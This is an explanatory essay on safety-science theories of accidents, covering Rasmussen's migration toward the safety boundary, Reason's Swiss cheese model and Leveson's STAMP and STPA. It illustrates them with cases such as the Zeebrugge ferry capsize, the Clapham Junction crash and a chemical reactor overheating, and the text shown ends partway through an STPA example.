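# Rasmussen, Leveson and Dekker on how complex systems become unsafe, and what their theories mean for governing AI

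## Why accident research turned from broken parts to whole systems

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen in hazardous work, such as running a chemical plant or flying an airliner, and how to prevent them. For much of the twentieth century, its practitioners looked for the part that broke or the person who made a mistake. Jens Rasmussen, Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker have argued that a large accident can happen without either. They developed their theories around ferries, reactors and spacecraft, but the theories now also bear on how companies build artificial intelligence (AI) and how governments regulate it.

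Rasmussen (1926–2018) was a Danish engineer who began by designing control and safety systems for industrial plants at Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that work migrates toward the limit of safety because the people doing it are always under pressure to save money and effort. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), works on software and systems engineering. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits on behaviour that safety depends on. Dekker comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, and has also flown as an airline pilot. In *Drift into Failure* (2011), he argues that complex organisations slide toward disaster through small decisions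 that each made sense at the time.

### Losses, hazards and the trouble with reliability

Theories like these need terms that describe an accident without assuming that something broke. Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) provides the most precise ones.

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system have agreed is unacceptable. Losses usually include death and injury, but those people decide what counts. Engineers planning a spacecraft to explore an icy moon counted it as a loss if microbes from Earth harmed any life there, or if a later mission found those microbes and mistook them for native life.

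A hazard is a state of the system that, together with bad conditions around it, leads to a loss. Toxic gas escaping from a plant is a hazard. Whether anyone dies depends on the wind and on who lives nearby, and the plant's designers control neither. Leveson doesn't count states that a system has to enter to do its job as hazards. Any aircraft in flight might crash, but an air traffic system has to let aircraft fly, so the hazard is two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation.

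In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses. Leveson deliberately left the word "failure" out of both definitions. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she complains that engineers learn to treat reliability and safety as the same thing.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, shows how reliable parts can make an unsafe system. As the craft came down, its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal, as expected. The software engineers had learned that such a signal meant touchdown, so their program shut off the descent engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. Conversely, a railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks is safe even though it may be unreliable enough to hold up trains every week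 for no reason.

Improving either reliability or safety can make the other worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher.

Systems theorists call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and that no part has it alone. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it will go into.

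A clean record does not settle whether a system is safe, either. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* (Carayon, Hancock and colleagues, 2015), which Leveson co-wrote, points out that an enterprise can run for a long time without mishap through luck, or because of how it collects and sorts its injury data. This makes it hard to argue that a system is becoming unsafe, since its record may look the same either way.

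### Dominoes

The older way of explaining an accident treats it as a chain of events, each causing the next. The best-known illustration is a row of five dominoes drawn by H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* first appeared in 1931. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives their labels as social environment and ancestry; fault of person; unsafe act and mechanical or physical hazard; accident; and injury. Heinrich wrote that the fall of the first domino brings down the whole row, but conceded that it often does not, because a person with faults may never act unsafely and an unsafe act may hurt nobody. He advised removing the middle domino by dealing with the unsafe act or the unguarded machine, which would prevent the injury.

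This is good advice for physical breakdowns, as Leveson grants. If moisture corrodes a pressurised tank until it ruptures, engineers can break the chain of events in several places. They can coat or thicken the steel, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, or put up mesh to catch the fragments.

The trouble starts when someone has to decide where the chain of events began. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables. Everybody survived because the pilot, who had worried about such a failure, had taught himself to fly the aircraft using only its engines. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers called for design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix meant to stop handlers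 from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

Leveson uses this story in *Engineering a Safer World* to argue against event chains in general, but it shows a narrower problem, which is that the method has no rule for where to stop. A chain can go back as far as the design of a door, and in 1972 several people had traced it there. Without a rule, the chain tends to end where it suits somebody. A manufacturer with an expensive design to defend, for example, benefits if it ends at the baggage handler.

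### Swiss cheese

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, wanted investigators to look further back than the actions of the person nearest the accident. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he reviewed disasters of the 1980s, including the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He argued that many of the causes of each disaster had been in place long before anything visibly went wrong.

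Reason also cited figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Problems of human performance made up 52 per cent of them. Yet Reason put the share that operators had initiated at only about 8 per cent, and traced most of the causes to maintenance work and to decisions higher up in the organisation. His 8 per cent matches the share that the institute attributed to failure to follow procedures (16 per cent of the 52 per cent), so he seems to have counted an operator's lack of knowledge or training as somebody else's failure. That choice is defensible, but in making it Reason assumed part of what he wanted to show.

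Reason became famous for the Swiss cheese model, which he explained to doctors in *Human error* (2000). A hazardous technology has several layers of defence, which may be people, procedures, or machinery such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Each layer is like a slice of Swiss cheese, except that its holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

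Reason gave two origins for the holes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the work, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses in the organisation that may lie dormant for years, such as too few staff, an alarm that nobody trusts, or a procedure that cannot work in practice. They come from decisions by designers, managers and the writers of procedures, which were not necessarily mistaken at the time. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. He thought latent conditions were the better target because safety staff can find and fix them before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

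The model spread widely. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who told an American advisory committee in 2000 about a conference where six speakers in a row had shown the diagram.

Reason was more guarded in 1990, when he compared latent failures to dormant pathogens in the body. He called the comparison "far from being a workable theory" and said it would be of little use if people could recognise latent failures only after a particular accident. The same test applies to Rasmussen's and Dekker's theories.

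A second difficulty is that the model makes it natural to answer an accident by adding another slice, or barrier. Stacking independent barriers so that no single failure causes a loss is called defence in depth, but an added barrier may not be independent of the others. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) gives the example of a cancer clinic where a second physicist checks every radiotherapy plan. If the clinic is very busy, both physicists are short of time and both may miss the same error. Extra barriers also hide failures, because when a backup catches a problem, the people at work seldom notice that the first barrier has gone. Reason himself had warned that elaborate defences make a system opaque to its own operators. Leveson and Dekker go further and class the model with Heinrich's dominoes, a reading that Hopkins rejects.

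### Following a plan and correcting a course

Rasmussen and Leveson took their alternative from control engineering. Suppose a timer turns a home's boiler on at six and off at eight, whatever the weather. The house will be stuffy on a mild morning and cold on a freezing one. Engineers call this open-loop control. Closed-loop control adds feedback, which is information about the actual state of a process that returns to its controller. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature, compares it with the one the owner has chosen, and switches the boiler on or off to close the gap.

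*Engineering a Safer World* lists four things that any controller must have: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model, however crude, of what state the process is in and what an action will do. For a thermostat, the first three are the chosen temperature, the boiler switch and the thermometer. If the thermostat sits in a patch of winter sun, its model is wrong because it treats the temperature of that spot as the temperature of the house. The house stays cold even though the thermometer, switch and boiler all work. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in much the same way, when its software treated the craft as landed while it was still in the air.

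A process can run open-loop, meaning without feedback, if nothing disturbs it, but it needs feedback to correct for continual outside disturbances. Wong and Pawlicki give this as the basic reason for treating safety as a control problem. Delay makes control harder because the process may have changed by the time a correction arrives.

Organisations have feedback loops too, but a company that writes a safety rule and assumes that everyone obeys it is operating without one. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants, usually for sensible reasons of workload and time. When civil servants want to disrupt work without striking, they follow the rules exactly, and everything slows down. A manager who knows only the rulebook therefore does not know how the work gets done. Better information is hard to get. Reason noted in 1990 that feedback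 about production is quick, clear and often pleasant, while feedback about safety is mostly negative, comes only now and then, and may compel attention only after a major accident.

### What changed after the war

NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) dates most formal safety engineering to the years after the Second World War, when nuclear power and civil aviation had to win over a doubtful public, chemical companies were coping with larger plants and deadlier substances, and the US Department of Defense was developing ballistic missiles. The missile builders were among the first to find that checking parts was not enough, because problems in the connections between components went unnoticed until they caused losses. The discipline called system safety grew out of that experience. It drew on systems theory, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy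 had developed in the 1930s and 1940s for systems too complex to understand one piece at a time.

By 1997 Rasmussen saw four changes that had made the problem worse. Technology was changing faster than management could, and legislation was slower still. Installations had grown, so the worst possible accident was larger. Information technology had connected systems so tightly that one decision could have effects across the world, as with computerised trading on Wall Street in 1987. Fierce competition made decision makers focus on short-term survival. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000), Rasmussen and Svedung concluded that hazards now change too often for companies to manage risk by responding to past accidents.

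Leveson's 2004 list overlaps with this one but puts more weight on software. Engineers could test earlier electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove design errors before anyone used them, so the main remaining danger was broken parts. They can't do that with systems that contain a lot of software. She also says that the time it took to turn a basic discovery into a product fell from about 30 years early in the twentieth century to two or three by its end.

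She describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did exactly that. But catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve released its contents into the open air. A duplicate computer with the same instructions would have done the same thing. Redundancy can also introduce new faults. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem was in the extra system that managed the two versions rather than in the control software itself.

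The sociologist Charles Perrow had already written about accidents that arise from these interactions. Leveson acknowledges that the problem is even older. High-pressure steam engines exploded for decades in the nineteenth century, until engineers understood what happened inside a boiler.

The evidence on whether the older methods had failed is mixed. *Engineering a Safer World* says that incremental improvements to traditional safety engineering had not made systems significantly safer. But Carayon and colleagues report progress on everyday injuries at work: deaths at work in the 27 countries of the European Union fell by nearly 20 per cent between 1998 and 2006, and serious work injuries in the United States by 32 per cent. The paper attributes part of this improvement to traditional research on how particular hazards injure particular workers. The case for a new approach is strongest for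 rare, very large accidents and for systems full of software, where too few events occur for statistical trends to show much.

Rasmussen's group at Risø compared its control systems with accident records and found that it had to study operators, then the people who arranged the operators' work, then their managers, and finally the law. Each discipline had useful models of its own level, but together the models did not explain the whole system. Local safety improvements kept failing because people adapted to them in ways nobody had predicted. So Rasmussen returned to control theory, this time treating legislators, managers and operators as parts of the same control loop.

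## Rasmussen's view that work migrates toward the boundary of safety

Rasmussen began by observing that instructions never fully settle how to do a job. A plan gives a target, and rules exclude some ways of reaching it, but many ways remain. People try them out and keep the ones that suit them, judging by workload, cost, the risk of failure or the enjoyment of exploring. The people who write instructions cannot foresee every local condition, and they usually have a single task in mind, while a worker may be doing several at once.

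Rasmussen therefore stopped describing work as a correct sequence of steps from which people sometimes stray. Accident reviews that take this view often find human error in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. This did not surprise him, because normal practice departs from the rules and an investigator can easily find somebody who broke one.

Rasmussen wanted to describe the limits within which people choose and the pressures on their choices. He compared this to the shift in physics from classical mechanics, which follows particles along their paths until they collide, to thermodynamics, which describes a gas by its boundaries and gradients without following individual molecules.

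### Three boundaries and two pressures

The central diagram of Rasmussen's 1997 paper shows a space of possible ways of working, enclosed by three boundaries. Work crosses the boundary of economic failure when it costs so much that the organisation goes bankrupt, and the boundary of unacceptable workload when it requires too much effort from people. The third boundary is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an accident if the crossing is irreversible.

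Two gradients, or steady pressures, act on work inside this space. Managers push it toward efficiency and away from economic failure. Workers try to do it with the least effort, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures push work toward the limit of acceptable performance, even if nobody involved wants less safety.

People also vary their methods from day to day as local conditions change. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Random variation alone would not move work in any particular direction, but it lets people discover which methods save money or effort. He wrote that the result will "very likely be a systematic migration toward the boundary".

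Campaigns for a "safety culture" push work away from the boundary. They lead people to treat a line somewhat short of the real boundary as the limit, and the diagram labels the gap between the two the error margin.

Rasmussen and Svedung found possible evidence of the effort gradient in a distribution warehouse, where workers loaded pallets with goods from order lists. The experienced workers made more mistakes than the newer ones. Rasmussen and Svedung's explanation was that experts take less care, to save time and effort, when they expect to catch their own slips. But they counted mistakes per worker rather than per order, so the experienced workers may have made more mistakes only because they handled more orders.

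Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, later applied the diagram to hospitals and added movement over time. They marked an operating point, where the organisation is currently working, and a marginal boundary, the limit that people in the organisation have come to accept. This boundary moves inward in a single step after a painful and well-publicised accident. During a long quiet period it creeps outward, because people cross it under pressure, nothing bad happens, and crossing it becomes ordinary practice.

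The operating point can also move suddenly. Cook and Rasmussen describe an American hospital where a patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed, and the patient in that bed was waiting for a place on a ward. The patient in the ward bed was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen call this "going solid", a term nuclear engineers use when a boiler fills completely with water and suddenly becomes hard to control. Spare beds would have absorbed the relative's delay, but a spare bed looks like waste to a manager under cost pressure.

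### How defence in depth decays

Rasmussen expected defence in depth to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates, because extra barriers hide failures. Someone who skips a check while the other barriers hold saves time and sees no sign of danger.

An invented example shows how far the decay can go before an accident. Suppose that four independent barriers stand between a fault in a plant and an explosion, and that each barrier fails 1 time in 100. All four fail together 1 time in 100 million. If each barrier decays until it fails 1 time in 5, all four fail together 1 time in 625, which makes an explosion 160,000 times as likely. Yet if the plant has ten such faults a year, it will still run for about 60 years on average between explosions, so most of its managers would retire without having had one.

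The person in charge of one barrier can't tell how much it matters, either. Switching it off raises the chance of an explosion for each fault to only 1 in a million if the other three barriers are in good order, but to 1 in 125 if they have decayed. Rasmussen made the same point without numbers when he wrote that the boundary of safe behaviour for one person depends on whether other people have breached their own defences.

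The example assumes that the decayed barriers still fail independently. If they tend to fail together, as the two physicists at the busy cancer clinic might, the example understates the plant's risk.

Rasmussen and Svedung describe a similar real case. On 27 November 1988, a technician rewired a railway signal near Clapham Junction in London. He should have cut back the old wires, taped their ends and bent them away from the terminals. Instead he pushed them aside, as he usually did, and this time he also left one connected at one end.

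Counting the wires would have revealed the mistake. The technician had 16 years' experience and a good reputation, but nobody had taught him to make a separate count. His supervisor was short of staff and spent the day helping another team. The testing engineer, who was filling the post temporarily, believed he only had to check that the signal worked. He had not counted wires for at least ten years.

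The loose wire did no harm for two weeks. Then the technician disturbed it while replacing a nearby relay, and it made a false connection. The next morning the signal failed to show red behind a stationary train, and another train ran into the stationary one. In 1985, British Rail had had three incidents that wire counts would have prevented. It responded by telling a team to raise the standard of testing, but didn't give the team adequate resources.

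Investigators often conclude that an accident like this was waiting to happen. Rasmussen took the phrase seriously and argued that if someone had prevented the slip that set off the accident, some other ordinary variation in somebody's work would very likely have set it off later. He therefore thought that searching for the root cause does little to help people design a better system.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

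Rasmussen thought that migration under competitive pressure, rather than a coincidence of independent errors, caused the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge and the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England. Chernobyl is an awkward example, since a Soviet power station had no commercial competitors. Zeebrugge is the best example of the four, and Rasmussen drew a diagram of its causes.

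On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. It capsized four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, of which the formal investigation that year had confirmed 188.

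The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his quarters. A chain-of-events explanation could end with him, but Rasmussen's diagram also covers ship and harbour design, cargo and passenger management, and the scheduling and operation of the ferry. Rasmussen and Svedung later filled in the details from the court's report.

The company had ordered the ship for the route between Dover and Calais, where the berths could load both of its car decks. The berth at Zeebrugge could load only one deck at a time, and at high tide its ramp reached the upper deck only if the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. Emptying the tanks took about half the crossing, so the ship went to sea with its bow low. A chief engineer asked for stronger pumps, but a director thought he was exaggerating the problem.

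The crossing from Zeebrugge took longer than the one from Calais and gave officers more time to rest, so the company put two deck officers under the captain instead of three, but did not revise their duties. It also pressed crews to leave early, and that evening the ferry was running late. The officer in charge of loading could have waited three minutes to see the doors close, but officers normally went straight to the bridge so that the ship could leave at once. An instruction required the loading officer to make sure that the doors were secure, but officers took this to mean checking that somebody was at the controls. The bosun, a senior member of the deck crew, was the last to leave the car deck and saw nobody there, but he told the court that "it has never been part of my duty to close the doors."

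The captain had no indicator on the bridge to show whether the doors were open. Nobody had reported a problem, so he assumed that the ship was ready, as the company's standing orders required. He accelerated past the harbour wall to 18 knots, the bow wave rose, and water poured onto the car deck.

Most of these decisions saved the company time, wages or equipment. Rasmussen emphasised that the people who made them worked in separate departments and could not see how their decisions combined. The court found that overloading had not caused the accident, although the lorries were on average 13 per cent heavier than declared and the ship weighed about 250 tons more than its builders had estimated.

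The details also count against Rasmussen's reading in one respect, because some people did see the danger, and the structure of the organisation did not hide it from the company's managers. The company's ships had sailed with bow or stern doors open on at least five earlier occasions, and managers knew of some of these but did not tell the other captains. One captain had asked for indicator lights on the bridge showing whether the doors were shut. When a director circulated the request, a colleague asked whether captains needed lights to tell them that a storekeeper was "awake and sober", and the company refused the request.

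A diagram of causes also doesn't show that anything had migrated. It shows how several decisions combined on one evening, and it would look much the same if the company had been careless from the start. A computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, but the pressures in it come from Rasmussen's own description.

### The AcciMap

The Zeebrugge accident involved decisions by people who never met, so Rasmussen and Svedung developed the AcciMap, a chart that could show all those decisions on one page. It has six levels, and they illustrate it with an oil spill in southern Sweden.

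On 18 January 1994 a lorry and trailer carrying 30 tons of diesel oil met another lorry that was blocking a narrow, snow-covered road. The driver was going too fast to stop safely. The trailer went into the ditch, tipped over and hit a boulder, and its tank split. The oil ran into a stream that supplied drinking water to a municipality of 28,000 people.

The lowest level of the chart shows the scene, including the boulder and the narrow road. The level above shows the sequence of events, from the blocked road to the split tank and the spreading oil. The other four levels show decisions by technical and operational managers, by company management and local government, by regulators and industry associations, and by national government. They include the haulage company's schedule, the road maintenance budget, the rules for tank design and the national transport policy. Lines connect each decision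 to its effects further down. The regional government had called for prompt safety measures on that stretch of road a month before the accident.

Rasmussen and Svedung wanted the AcciMap to help people improve the system rather than assign responsibility, so they included anyone who could have changed the outcome by deciding differently, whether or not that person had broken a rule or made a mistake. This deals with part of the problem in the DC-10 cargo door case, since an investigator who has to fill in six levels can't stop at the baggage handler. The investigator still judges which decisions could have made a difference, so two investigators might draw different charts of the same accident. But the AcciMap has a symbol for a condition that the investigator chose not to trace further, so a reader can at least see where the inquiry stopped.

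A chart of one accident tends to lead only to remedies for that accident. Rasmussen and Svedung therefore combined charts of several accidents into a general chart for an activity such as transporting dangerous goods. They used it to list the organisations to study, then mapped the instructions passing down between them and the information coming back up. They hoped to find and repair gaps in that exchange before the next accident.

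Rasmussen also used tanker and ferry accidents to map conflicts of interest across the shipping industry. He attributed weak control of ships partly to the depressed market of the 1980s, when competition had made insurers and national authorities ineffective as checks on shipowners. The pressures in his diagram thus act on the people who are supposed to supervise the work as well as on those who do it.

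### Wider margins, safety campaigns and visible boundaries

Rasmussen expected that if the margin between normal work and loss of control were widened to improve safety, people would adapt and use up the extra margin. A driver whose brakes work better on a wet road, for instance, can go faster or brake later. He cited two studies as evidence that changes in behaviour can offset a safety measure: a German one that compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, and a Danish one of separate cycle paths in Copenhagen.

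The psychologist Gerald Wilde had called this risk homeostasis, meaning that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive constant. Rasmussen doubted that people track anything as abstract as risk. He thought they respond to how the car or machine handles, and so stay close to the point where they would lose control. Safety then depends more on what happens at that point than on how far away it was to begin with. A new design that allows higher speeds but gives less warning or less room to recover may make people less safe.

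His 1997 paper gives no figures for how much of a safety gain people use up. The fall in deaths at work that Carayon and colleagues reported suggests that some of the gain remains in at least some workplaces. Cook and Rasmussen argued more cautiously that the benefits of hospital computer systems "may be offset" if staff come to accept working closer to the limit.

Safety campaigns are another option. Rasmussen credited such efforts with much of the safety that industry had already achieved. But a campaign works only while somebody keeps it up, because the pressures it opposes come from the work itself and persist. He doubted that further general campaigns would improve safety much.

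Rasmussen preferred to find the boundary, make it visible to the people whose decisions matter, and let them learn to cope near it. People tend to adapt, and this approach lets them adapt to the real limit instead of discovering it by accident. He also thought it could be more efficient. Working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that pressure will erode unpredictably.

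The lights that the ferry captain asked for would have done this cheaply, as would the automatic gauges that a captain proposed for measuring how deep the ships sat in the water. The captain of the *Herald* admitted that his officers did not take regular readings and entered made-up figures in the log. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." But he also asked whether decision makers are competent to act on what they see and committed to safety, and better instruments can't give them that competence or commitment.

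Rasmussen and Svedung report a small trial in the warehouse of feedback about delivery errors rather than danger. The company had collected customers' complaints for years without analysing them. It then began telling workers about the mistakes in their own orders. Over the next eight months, workers sent the wrong product steadily less often, but missing items and wrong quantities became more common when the warehouse was busy. The figures start only when the feedback did, so we can't tell how much of the improvement it caused.

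Staying within the boundary depends on being able to locate it, which Rasmussen thought was much easier in some kinds of work than in others. The designers of a nuclear or chemical plant can't wait to learn from accidents, so they calculate which conditions must hold for the plant to be safe. He wanted operators to check the plant against those conditions every day. In the invented plant with four barriers, regular tests of each barrier would show that its failure rate had risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 long before all four failed together. He conceded that finding the boundary in less structured work was "still a research issue".

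Cook and Rasmussen were more pessimistic eight years later. They wrote that the boundary's precise position is uncertain in practice and that only accidents reveal it unambiguously. If so, nobody can make it fully visible in a hospital the way a light can show an open door. They suggested tracking the operating point instead, and asking whether people in the organisation agree about where it is, but said hardly anyone was working on this. Staff in the full hospitals also had reasons to conceal the operating point. A unit short of nurses could get more by overstating how ill its patients were, and could delay a new admission by saying an empty bed was still being cleaned.

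## Leveson's view that accidents are failures of control

Rasmussen explained the pressures that move work toward the boundary of safety, but he and Cook doubted that anyone could locate that boundary precisely in places like hospitals. Leveson accepts his account of the pressures and adds a way to write the boundary down as a list of limits and check whether anyone or anything can enforce each one.

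Leveson's theory is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It holds that accidents happen when safety constraints, the limits on behaviour needed to avoid a hazard, are not adequately enforced. Analysts apply the theory using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to investigate one afterwards.

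### Constraints instead of events

If safety emerges from the way parts interact, engineers have to constrain those interactions, because perfecting each part won't make the system safe. For example, a ferry must not leave port with its bow doors open, and a lander must not cut its engines before it reaches the ground. To explain an accident, investigators using STAMP identify the constraint that the system violated and ask why the controls did not enforce it.

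At the Bhopal pesticide plant, for example, water had to be kept away from a chemical called MIC. An account of the accident as a chain of events might start with the maintenance workers who washed out some pipes without inserting a disc to block the water. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson also asks why the plant's many other controls did not prevent or contain the leak. These included refrigeration, gauges, a scrubber to clean escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it, safety audits and emergency procedures.

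Leveson uses the word "control" broadly, to include managers and computers but also fences, maintenance schedules, laws and self-interest. Passive controls work simply by being there. For example, if the circuit for a high-power outlet runs through the door that covers it, opening the door cuts the power. An active control has to detect the open door, interpret the signal and switch off the power before anyone touches the outlet, and it can fail at each step. Software-based active controls have replaced many passive ones because software is lighter, more flexible and works over long distances. Software has also removed physical limits on how complicated a design can become, which Leveson calls "the curse of flexibility".

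Broken parts still matter in STAMP. If a valve breaks, the investigator asks why manufacturing, inspection and maintenance did not prevent the breakage, and why the breakage led to a loss.

STAMP is so broad that no accident could count as evidence against it. *Engineering a Safer World* attributes every accident either to a controller that did not enforce a safety constraint or to suitable commands that were not carried out, and those two cases cover everything that could happen. The useful test is whether people who use STAMP find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

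### The control structure

A control structure consists of the levels of people, organisations and machines that direct a process. Commands go down through the levels and feedback comes back up. Leveson's general diagram for a regulated American industry has two of these hierarchies side by side, one for developing a product and one for operating it. Both run from Congress down through regulators, courts and insurers to company management, and then to the people who do the work. Congress passes laws, and learns how well they work from government reports, hearings, lobbying and accidents.

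The two hierarchies also have to communicate with each other. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what it assumed in its safety analysis about how they would fly and maintain the aircraft, and the airlines have to tell the manufacturer how the aircraft performs in service.

Leveson built on Rasmussen and Svedung's hierarchy, which runs from government down to the workplace. Her main objections were that their model concentrated on operations, treating engineering design as an outside input, and that it still described what happened at each level as a chain of events. She extended the control loops down into the machine and added system development alongside operations.

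Leveson applied the idea to drinking water in Ontario, Canada, where bacteria had contaminated a small town's supply. The water system had two safety constraints: water quality must not be compromised, and if it is, public health measures must reduce people's exposure. The provincial government was responsible for setting up regulators, paying for them and checking their work. Local utilities had to add enough chlorine and measure how much remained in the water. That measurement gives quick feedback about possible contamination. Testing samples for bacteria is more accurate but slower, so a safe water system needs both.

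In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn against assuming that everybody obeys the commands shown in a diagram. An arrow from air traffic control to a pilot shows only that controllers can send instructions. An instruction may be wrong or may never arrive, and a pilot may rightly refuse it to keep the flight safe. The analyst has to consider all of these possibilities.

### Process models

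The four conditions for control in the earlier thermostat example (a goal, the power to act, a model and a way to observe) come from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In STAMP, the goal includes the safety constraints the controller has to enforce.

The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had a goal, to leave port with the doors shut, and he could have kept the ship at the berth. But the bridge had no indicator light, so he could not correct his belief that the doors were closed.

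That belief was part of his process model, which is a controller's picture of the process it controls. It may exist in a person's mind, a written procedure or software. The model has to cover the current state of the process, how that state can change, and how the important quantities should relate to each other. Managers need process models too. A refinery manager's model should include how well the safety equipment has been maintained and whether workers are following the safety requirements.

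A process model can be wrong from the start or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or misleading. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel indicated that a valve had moved when it had not, because the indicator was wired to show the electrical signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

People who supervise automation need a model of the automation as well as of the process. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without a signal that the aircraft was on the ground, the automation would not deploy the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft. The pilots had the wrong model of what the automation was doing. They expected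 the reversers to deploy as usual and called for high engine power to stop sooner, which instead pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

Developers can also have a wrong model of their own work. A Titan rocket failed to deliver a Milstar military satellite because of a typing error in the data its control software used. Nobody was testing the software with the real data, because each group of developers thought another group was doing it.

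### The reactor accident, step by step

The English chemical reactor described earlier shows how all this can produce an accident without a broken part. The main constraint was that the contents must stay below a certain temperature. The designers meant to achieve this with a water-cooled condenser, so enough water had to flow through it whenever catalyst went into the reactor. One computer controlled both the catalyst and the water. As a sequence of commands and feedback, the accident looks like this:

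1. The computer added catalyst and began to increase the flow of cooling water.
2. A sensor reported that a gearbox was low on oil. This feedback concerned the gearbox and carried no information about how much cooling the reaction needed.
3. The program treated the signal as a fault in the plant. Its instructions for a fault were the same whether the reactor was idle or had just received catalyst.
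4. The computer left every control where it was, so it stopped increasing the water flow while the reaction continued to produce heat, and the reactor overheated.

The computer had a goal, working valves and working sensors, but its process model was inadequate. The instruction to leave everything alone would be sensible for a plant in a steady state, where unchanged controls keep conditions roughly constant. The program did not account for a reaction that was already under way and still needed more cooling.

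STAMP's categories overlap here, so an analyst could also blame the control algorithm, the rule that turned the fault signal into a command to hold everything still. Either way, the mistake began with the people who specified the rule, because the programmers had done what they were told.

Leveson's proposed rule would not have been enough to prevent the reactor from overheating. It requires the software to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve, and she suggests that a mechanical interlock could have enforced a similar rule. By her account, water was already flowing when the fault signal arrived, but too slowly. An adequate constraint would have to specify how much water the reaction needs and how soon.

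### How STPA looks for hazards

STPA has four steps. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with the brakes of an airliner, but they are easier to follow with the reactor.

Analysts first define the losses and hazards. The losses for the reactor might be injury, damage to the plant and pollution. Two hazards are that the contents exceed a safe temperature and that the plant releases chemicals into the air. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out individual components. A hazard called "water valve failure" would direct attention to one cause before anyone had considered the others.

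Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out, such as that the reactor's contents must stay below a given temperature. They also write constraints for what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For the reactor, they would need to consider where the relief valve should send the chemicals, because a valve that opens into the air may save the vessel but expose people nearby.

Next, they model the control structure. They can start with a few boxes and add detail later. For the reactor, the computer would be above the catalyst and water valves, and the plant's staff would be above the computer. The model shows which commands and feedback each controller can send or receive, rather than the layout of pipes and wires. Drawing it may already reveal a problem, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the feedback it needs.

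The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. For the command to increase the flow of cooling water, the four types might look like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The computer adds catalyst but does not increase the water flow |
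| The controller gives an unsafe command | The computer adds catalyst and sets the water flow to a level that is too low |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer increases the flow only after the reactor has overheated |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer stops increasing the flow before it reaches the level that the reaction needs |

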